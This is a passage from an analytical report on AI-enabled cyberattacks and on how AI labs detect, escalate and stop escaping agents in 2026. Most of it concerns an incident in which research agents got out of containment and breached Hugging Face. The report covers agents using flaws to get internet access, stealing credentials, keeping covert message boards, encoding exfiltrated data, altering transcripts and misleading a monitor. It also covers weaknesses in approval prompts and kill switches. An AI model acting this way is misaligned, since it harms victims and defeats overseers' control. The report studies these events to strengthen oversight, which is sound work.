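Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has a clearer example of agents working continuously. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, set up agents that searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, even while the group was away. One part of the search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month, but Anthropic doesn't say how many turned out to be real.

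Another actor found a method that worked against one AI company and repeated it against about thirty in roughly four days. A criminal affiliated with the ShinyHunters extortion group used agents to collect over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. That averages about one set a minute, an unremarkable rate.

Some intrusions were also quick from beginning to end. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security firm Sysdig recorded on 10 May. An attacker got in through a flaw in a public programming notebook, and what looked like an AI agent then led the rest of the attack. It took less than an hour from the first exploit to the theft of data from a database. Security companies tend to publish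 striking cases like these, and Anthropic says that the cases it has published are not typical misuse.

### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent left alone overnight is useful to an attacker only if it can finish a long job without getting stuck. AISI measures this with self-contained hacking tasks, each rated by how long it would take a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which AISI estimates that the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

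The horizon bears on the third kind of machine speed, because an agent with a longer horizon can go further before a person has to step in. It does not measure how fast the agent works, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes or in two days.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate (a factor of about 2.8) and 94 minutes at the faster one (about 5.9).

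Two models then beat both trends. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

The upward trend is well supported. Leaving out any one of the earlier models only changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, and METR's separate tests of software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact rate is less certain, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per task to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

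AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps in sequence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks. A later version of the model completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. The hardened network that newer models took over in December had no human defenders either. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these abilities would work against defended systems in the real world.

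### From a flaw's publication to its use

The most quoted figures on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws come from Mandiant, Google's security company. The average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attackers used the flaw before a fix was available.

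Most of this fall happened before there were agents capable of running an attack. The time had already dropped from 63 days to −1 by 2024, and AISI's trend in hacking ability begins only late that year. AI may have contributed to the last six days of the fall, but this series can't show whether it did.

The average can also be negative when attackers exploit most flaws only after a fix is available. Suppose they exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it. The average is (9 × 5 − 115)/10, or −7 days, although defenders had five days to protect themselves against nine of the ten flaws. A median would be more informative for somebody deciding how fast to install updates.

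The average depends on two skills: working out what a published fix repairs, and finding zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. The first can reduce the interval to nearly nothing, but never below zero. The criminal system that Google described in November used it to turn published fixes into attacks. Only attacks on zero-days can make the interval negative, so a negative average depends on people or agents finding them.

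Headlines about Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report often use a different figure, 22 seconds. This is the time between one criminal group breaking into a system and a second group receiving the access. This handoff used to take hours. The report attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups, often with automated processes. The figure doesn't measure how fast an AI system attacks.

The median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's data rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, as HaystackID reports, mainly because Mandiant investigated many cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities, for which the median was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that criminals aim for speed while espionage groups aim to stay inside for as long as possible.

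Mandiant (2026) bases its figures for 2025 on targeted attacks that its consultants investigated that year. The figures leave out victims who never called in a firm like Mandiant, and all attacks in 2026. Mandiant also sells services to companies worried about fast attackers. This doesn't make its figures wrong, and the report also found that attackers went unnoticed for longer, which does little to help Mandiant sell protection against fast attacks.

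### What people still do

People still choose the targets in most of the criminal operations that investigators have described in detail. According to Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated most of its cases, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes these people as often being overseers rather than hands-on operators. In another campaign, which compromised at least 14 companies, logs show that the attacker gave Claude high-level goals and Claude worked out the technical steps, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*.

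More ordinary misuse involves less autonomy. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69 per cent, people had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, a step that agents carried out themselves in the campaigns above. The sample isn't random, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. But it is much broader than a collection of the most notable cases, and gives a better idea of what a typical criminal using AI was doing up to March 2026.

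Attackers also still rely heavily on old weaknesses. Most of the intrusions by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised credentials, and GTG-1002 mainly used freely available hacking tools. This is partly reassuring, since defenders know how to cancel a leaked password. However, in a passage that Willison quotes, Hugging Face concluded from its own case that fast, automated attacks make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more paths into a system and replace failed ones sooner.

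Trying more paths into a company makes an attacker more likely to get in, even if each attempt is as slow as before. If each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 20 paths has about a 2 per cent chance of getting in. With 2,000 paths, the chance is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2,000). A company that was safe because nobody had the patience to try every path would no longer be safe.

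Defenders have the same tools as attackers, with some handicaps. Hugging Face first noticed the July intrusion through an AI system that sorts its security alerts, then used AI agents to read more than 17,000 logged events. When it tried to use commercial models for the investigation, their filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, AI Central reports. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines.

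Attackers have also automated evading detection. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic says such a group could "at least in theory" evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it does not claim to have measured this.

### Faster or more numerous

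The evidence that attacks are "more numerous" is stronger if that means one operator can now do more at once. Anthropic watched one group pursue several targets in parallel, Dream recovered files from another that ran eight agents together, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a single attack. These examples come from different investigators with different kinds of records, but they don't show whether the total number of attacks has risen. Guru and colleagues say that more actors are using AI, but their evidence is accounts that Anthropic caught, and some of the people using those accounts would have attacked somebody without AI.

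How well the evidence supports the claim that attacks are faster depends on how speed is measured. Agents can issue requests faster than a person can type, but so could older automated tools. Complete intrusions that take one to three hours are fast, but none of these sources compares them with human attacks on similar victims, so we can't tell how much time the agents saved. Agents probably save most of that time between steps, when a person would have to read the results, decide what to try next, or sleep.

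Several AI-run attacks have been reported, but no data series tracks their pace. The September 2025 campaign and the July 2026 Taiwan operation can't be compared to show a trend, because Anthropic counted requests in the first and Dream counted agents, waves and stolen accounts in the second. Time to exploitation has followed a trend for years, but AI can't explain most of it. AISI's tests show a trend that clearly concerns AI, but they measure ability in a laboratory.

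Guru and colleagues come closest to showing a trend in real attacks. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and their score reflects the AI's contribution and the potential harm, but not speed. If Mandiant keeps its methods unchanged, its 2026 figures should give the first comparison between a year with many agent-run attacks and the years before it.

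## How quickly people notice, decide and stop

Whether oversight works depends on how quickly people stop an attack compared with how quickly it does its damage. Published timestamps allow this comparison for a few incidents in 2026.

### The response-time test

Response time has four parts. Detection is the time until a monitor or a person picks up the activity. Escalation is the time until the alert reaches somebody who can act on it. Decision is the time that person needs to judge it, and shutdown is the time from the order until the last agent stops. Oversight works in time only if

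detection + escalation + decision + shutdown < time to serious harm,

with both sides measured from the start of the harmful activity.

Total response time is the sum of the time taken to notice, decide and stop, so a company can't make up for one very slow step by speeding up the others. If detection takes 11 days, cutting shutdown from an hour to a minute barely changes the total.

The answer also depends on what counts as serious harm, because intrusions usually do their damage in stages. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded their malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and a server leaked its settings three minutes later. According to noze, a stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers at 22:43 that evening. The agents took source code at 00:50 on 13 July, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 that day, after staff had cut their network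 access. Hugging Face's response therefore took about 58 hours from the first leak. No team of people could have prevented that leak in three minutes, but a response within 18 hours would have prevented the wider administrator access, and one within 44 hours would have prevented the source code theft.

OpenAI gives times to the minute for most of the main events. The table applies the test to four stretches of the incident.

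| From | To | Time available | Response | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents become administrators of the package service, 26 June, 20:15 | They run their own code inside it, 29 June, 04:55 | 57 hours | Alert on 27 June, but staff let the run continue | Decision |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Hugging Face's first leak, 11 July, 04:38 | 76.5 hours | OpenAI began stopping runs after 11 days and 17 hours | Detection |
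| First leak, 11 July, 04:38 | Agents share live credentials, 05:04 | 26 minutes | Hugging Face cut the agents off after about 58 hours | Escalation, though 26 minutes was probably too short anyway |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Agents read 956 secrets, from 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | OpenAI began stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | Speed |

In June, people had plenty of time. Even if the alert came in the last minute of 27 June, the responders had almost 29 hours before the agents ran code inside the service. They worked out what the agents were doing and advised against stopping the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that an internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access about a month earlier, more than six weeks before the first leak. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier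 response", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The delay after May may also have let a new model learn from the message board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for this "highly persistent" model to 11 June, about two weeks after that team's observation. It was apparently the research model that later led the attack. If OpenAI had closed the board within those two weeks, the model could not have learned from it.

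Slow human reactions did not cause the failure of 8 July. Someone who checked the package service's outgoing traffic once a day would have had three chances to notice the agents before they reached Hugging Face's servers, although the traffic might not have looked suspicious.

On 19 July, the agents acted faster than people who had already received a warning. After reading the secrets, the agents took full control of the underlying server at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, nearly three hours too late to protect the secrets. That was fairly quick by ordinary office standards, especially as the alert had come at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

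Most of the important dates fell on weekends. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and the escape of 20 September, when a model reached an outside chatbot, happened on a Sunday. This may be a coincidence, or perhaps staff leave long runs going over the weekend. Either way, a response time measured on a weekday afternoon would be misleading. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week".

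Shutdown also took much longer than it appears from the table. OpenAI did not delete the agents' new administrator account until 00:55 on 20 July, more than eight hours after the agents had created it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running. The signing key that agents used on 19 July was left over from a theft on 13 July, so a shutdown is incomplete if the agents' stolen keys still work.

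### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

In August, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for its monitoring system to notify staff after concerning activity is flagged. If the system pages the safety, security and research teams, they have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that should now stop a model within 35 seconds of the decision. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the whole process takes about an hour.

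On 19 July, taking an hour to stop the agents after the 12:03 alert would have been fast enough. They would have stopped by around 13:04, about 1 hour and 40 minutes before they began reading the secrets. An hour would have been too slow to interrupt the 26-minute step at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have prevented that step by stopping the agents at any time in the previous three days. An hour is therefore fast enough if the company responds when it notices the escape instead of waiting for the theft.

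However, the hour starts only when a monitor flags the activity. The targets don't limit how long detection takes, and it was by far the longest part of OpenAI's response to the July escape.

The rule about false alarms may matter more than the number of minutes, because it changes what happens when people are unsure. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule it should stop unless somebody can show that the flag is wrong. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm. Staff could still let a run continue when it should stop if they use "false alarm" to mean "probably harmless".

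OpenAI is also working out which behaviour requires escalation and who may order a pause. It says agents can misbehave in ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. This work is sensible because in July the information about the message board never reached the leaders who needed it.

The September escape is the best real test so far. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, it took 11 and a half days to get from internet access to the alert that led to a response. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed in the September escape. Neither account includes the time when the model lost its connection, so the 18 minutes cover detection and escalation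 but not the whole response. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days afterwards, but the length of the pause doesn't show how quickly it stopped.

OpenAI also overstates what its replay of the July attack shows. In a statement carried by The Tribune, it said it believes the replay's early alert would have let responders step in "well before our models were able to access external services". That is reasonable for Hugging Face, where responders would have had more than a day to act. But the alert would probably have come on the evening of 9 July, and agents had been running code on the machine at Modal, another outside company, since 08:30 that morning.

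### Discovery and disclosure

In most of the other escapes, the agents had finished long before anyone knew. The next table shows separately how long the responsible organisation and the public took to find out.

| Case | Activity | Responsible organisation found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July, 12 days after they first reached the internet | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
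| Anthropic, three cases | April to July | 24 July, up to 16 weeks later | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August, about seven months later | 9 September |
| Google's Gemini | May | By late July, if Irregular's account is right, two to three months later | 18 September, by the Wall Street Journal |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 25 to 28 July | 28 July, up to three days later | August |
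| OpenAI's September escape | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Late September |

The victim sometimes notices first. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so it would have detected the attack around 11 July, the day of the first leak. But noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline says that several security tools produced signals, and nobody gave them high enough priority to work out what was happening during the attack. Both accounts may be true if the tools registered the intrusion around 11 July and people understood it later.

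Working out what happened also takes time, and a victim can't cancel a password it doesn't know was stolen. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent out of Hugging Face, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The company had to reproduce the agents' encoding to find the rest. It used AI to analyse the logs and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

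Anthropic's case shows that nearly all of a long delay can come before anybody looks. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until Thursday 23 July. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and it contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. Anthropic was also much more cautious than OpenAI had been in June, though it had the advantage of having just read about OpenAI's mistake. It stopped its evaluations on a suspicion, while OpenAI's responders kept a run going after they had confirmed what the agents were doing.

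By July the runs had ended, so Anthropic could not have limited these intrusions by responding quickly. But two of the victims had not noticed the intrusions, so they had no reason to replace the credentials Claude had taken. A victim can therefore remain at risk for months after the agent stops.

A delay in disclosure deprives other companies of a warning, though it doesn't give the agents more time. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led to several discoveries at other companies in about ten days. Google's case stayed out of public view for about seven weeks after that.

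### Approving each action

A company can avoid racing to stop an agent by making it wait for permission before it acts. No harm occurs while the agent waits, so the person can take a minute or a day to decide. This works well for a few important decisions, but it quickly becomes impractical when a person has to approve every action.

Hugging Face recovered 7,677 agent actions from 11 July. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need 64 hours, or eight working days, to approve them, and investigators may not have recovered every action. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. If each agent asked for permission once a minute and each request took 30 seconds to answer, OpenAI would need 600 people on duty at all times. That would require about 2,500 staff working 40 hours a week (600 × 168/40).

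Few companies would pay for that, so they ask the user, who has other work to do. The programmer who gave Claude Code blanket permissions in 2025 is only one example, but the incentive is easy to understand. If an agent asks a question at one in the morning and its user wakes at eight, the job is delayed by seven hours. A user who wants it finished by morning will probably tell the agent not to ask.

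Tired reviewers also make mistakes, and an agent may try again after a refusal. If a reviewer wrongly approves one dangerous request in ten, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of seven attempts gets through is 52 per cent (1 − 0.9^7). Rejecting a request therefore has to make the next one harder, perhaps by pausing the agent after two refusals.

Even an attentive reviewer may not see the danger in a single action. When OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, they wrote messages in the names of new folders on the package service. A reviewer asked to approve one of those folders would reasonably have said yes. The danger became clear only when many folders were viewed together, but an approval prompt usually shows one command at a time.

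Asking users for permission less often helps with both problems. A sandbox like Claude Code's removes most permission requests, so users can focus on actions outside it. OpenAI recommends a mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. But users then see only the calls the reviewing model passes on, so their judgement helps only if the model chooses those calls well.

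The group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign had a more workable arrangement. Its operators let Claude work for hours and stepped in at a few points, such as before it moved from scouting to breaking in. A developer could require approval before an agent contacts a new outside system or uses a credential it has found. This would have produced very few approval requests in most of the 2026 tests, where agents had no legitimate reason to do either. It would not have been enough on its own in July, when OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw to get internet access instead of asking for it, so an approval rule also needs a barrier that the agent can't bypass.

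### Automatic shutdown

If people are too slow and can't approve everything in advance, a company can let software stop an agent without waiting for them. OpenAI is building part of this into its paging system, which would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Control Room already goes further, because a model that monitors the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can order a stop on its own. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission before producing an answer, so Control Room stops a job by denying permission.

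The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. There is little urgency, since the other parts of the response take far longer.

At the speed of the September case, a monitor would have flagged the 26-minute step within 15 minutes, and an automatic stop would have followed 35 seconds later, about ten minutes before the step finished. If a person had to look first, the total would have been 18 minutes plus the time needed to decide, which could be up to 30 minutes under OpenAI's rule. The 15 minutes come from a single escape, though, and a monitor might take longer to recognise a different one. The three-minute step from malicious file to first leak would have finished before even an automatic stop.

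The most obvious drawback of stopping automatically is that it sometimes stops harmless work. Let p be the chance that a flag is real, H the harm that a stop prevents when the flag is real, and C the harm that a false stop causes. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, so H must be more than (1 − p)/p times C. In the example of the company with 30,000 runs a day, about 1 flag in 477 was real before a second review and about 1 in 6 after it. H would therefore have to be more than about 476 times C to justify stopping before the second review, or about 5 times C to justify stopping after it.

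| What the system stops | Invented cost of a false stop | Harm needed if 1 flag in 477 is real | Harm needed if 1 in 6 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $50 | $23,800 | $250 |
| A large training run | $1 million | $476 million | $5 million |

A break-in at another company could easily cost more than $23,800, so automatically pausing a single agent makes sense even with a fairly poor monitor. Stopping a whole training run requires much better evidence. Companies can reduce the cost of stopping by letting paused agents resume and by stopping only the agents involved. OpenAI says it is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task. In July it began with ExploitGym and took days to find every version of the research model.

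The calculation also leaves out how false stops affect staff. If a system keeps interrupting useful work, engineers will want exceptions, and each exception is a place where an escape can go unnoticed. Staff may instead pay less attention because they expect the software to catch everything.

The other worry is that the automatic stop depends on a second AI. If an agent's false account of what it is doing misleads the monitor, as happened with one of Anthropic's monitors in a trial, the stop never happens. A person might have been misled too, but one monitoring model may make the same mistake about thousands of agents. It would therefore be unwise to remove the simpler triggers that don't depend on a model's judgement. For example, a rule can stop any sealed test as soon as it contacts an outside address, without assessing the agent's intentions.

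If Control Room breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, all requests to the models stop until it recovers. This is the safer way to fail, because an agent that disabled Control Room would shut itself down. But it also makes Control Room an attractive target, since anyone who disabled it could halt much of OpenAI's research. When The Insider described the system, this shutdown rule covered OpenAI's most advanced research and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system, because Control Room could not stop them.

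Stopping a model doesn't always stop the harm it has started. In July, one agent installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. Even if OpenAI had shut down all its agents, the program would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. Mythos 5's malicious package also stayed public until PyPI removed it, whether or not the model was still running.

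For steps that take minutes, the only reliable protection is to keep the agent from starting them. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment. If OpenAI records when each attempt began and ended, the exercises could also show how long the company takes to stop one.

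## Who can check the companies' accounts

Only OpenAI can see how those exercises turn out, and it decides what to publish about them. The same is true of most of the evidence that its containment has improved since July. OpenAI itself reported both the hundredfold fall in out-of-scope attacks and the replay in which its monitors raised the alarm 30 hours early.

A company can mislead people without saying anything false, because it chooses what to describe. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's August report left out the prompt it had given the agents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public has detailed accounts of only a handful of those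 cases.

Companies can also be wrong about their own incidents. In July Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up for its incidents, but by September it had also found faults in its models.

An outsider's ability to correct a company's account depends on what the outsider can see, who sets the terms, and whether anyone can make the company disclose information it would rather withhold. Hugging Face's timeline is so useful because victims can publish without anyone's permission. But a victim can see only its own machines, so Hugging Face could not have known about OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

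### METR's study of four companies

The broadest outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came before the summer's disclosures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored agents. METR then assessed whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

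METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish it or to seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality.

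METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This finding is reassuring only if the company is looking. The July attack fits it fairly well, since the agents continued for days before anyone at OpenAI investigated and lost their access once people did.

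The finding is also old, because METR's assessment ended on 16 March, five weeks before the earliest misuse of the package service that OpenAI has found. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared yet.

METR only studied agents that companies use internally, so the report doesn't cover criminals or released products. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact their own non-public information. They could also leave at any point before approving its release, and METR would not have told anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

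METR says it accepted this because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the report whose containment is worst. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of any voluntary arrangement, though METR stands by its conclusions.

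### The terms of the July investigation

METR and Redwood Research had narrower terms when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The period excluded the May message boards and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's servers on 19 July.

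The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, and the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, but the question was worth asking because many of the tasks may have been impossible.

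The agreement kept the investigators from examining the questions that matter most for judging containment: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the planned repairs were adequate, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so their work doesn't confirm it.

OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the investigation went on, though that access remained limited. The original plan was for a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's.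 If they had published after two days, they would have misunderstood who was organising the agents' work.

They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotations from the raw chains of thought to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private report. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state that they disclose any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

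Critics argued online that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. Some objected to the short period and the fixed list of questions, and one thought METR should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused to include the events leading up to the attack. Others pointed out that OpenAI could choose not to invite METR next time. They wanted something closer to an air-accident inquiry, in which the airline doesn't choose the investigators or edit the findings.

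In their reply, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh process would discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The report's findings on what the agents did deserve a good deal of trust, because some of them, such as the altered transcripts, are awkward for OpenAI. But the critics are right about the larger gap, which is that the report contains almost nothing on whether OpenAI's containment was adequate or has been repaired. That omission isn't evidence of either.

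In October, after METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's older monitoring system, OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

### Pauses

A pause is the most reliable containment measure while it lasts, because an agent that isn't running can't escape. After it ends, the pause helps only if the company used the time to fix something.

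OpenAI has paused twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August the company halted some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

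The September escape came 23 days after that run restarted, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had used the pause to find and fix flaws in its research environment. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now train on stored copies of web pages.

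The second pause therefore led to a change in design, not only a delay. But OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, the public could not have known that the most capable models were running again, or judged whether they should have been.

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations in July. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it said in a post of 31 August.

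Both companies decided for themselves when to stop, what to stop and when the danger had passed. Outsiders can't see whether a training run is going on, so the public has to trust the companies that they paused at all.

### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed writing safety cases before it continues its most advanced training. This would at least replace a general statement of confidence with an argument that other people could criticise.

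In one of the company's new outside assessments, Apollo Research will examine four claims that such an argument might contain. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, quotes the claims in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

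The last claim supports two of the others. If a model could plan a subversion without writing anything incriminating, clean test results and a clean record of internal use would both be much weaker evidence. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder for monitors to read than its predecessor's, so an outside assessor should examine the last claim most closely.

The value of a safety case also depends on who can reject it. Britain's nuclear regulator can refuse permission if an operator's case is poor. If OpenAI writes and judges the case itself before starting the run, the public gets another company statement, though a more useful one because it includes the company's reasoning.

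### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

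OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring later. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to contracting than to public oversight.

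The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on press reports and, for the two arrangements at OpenAI, on the evaluators' own announcements: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
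| Can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
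| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Redactions, and staff remarks only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them independently | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the July investigators until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

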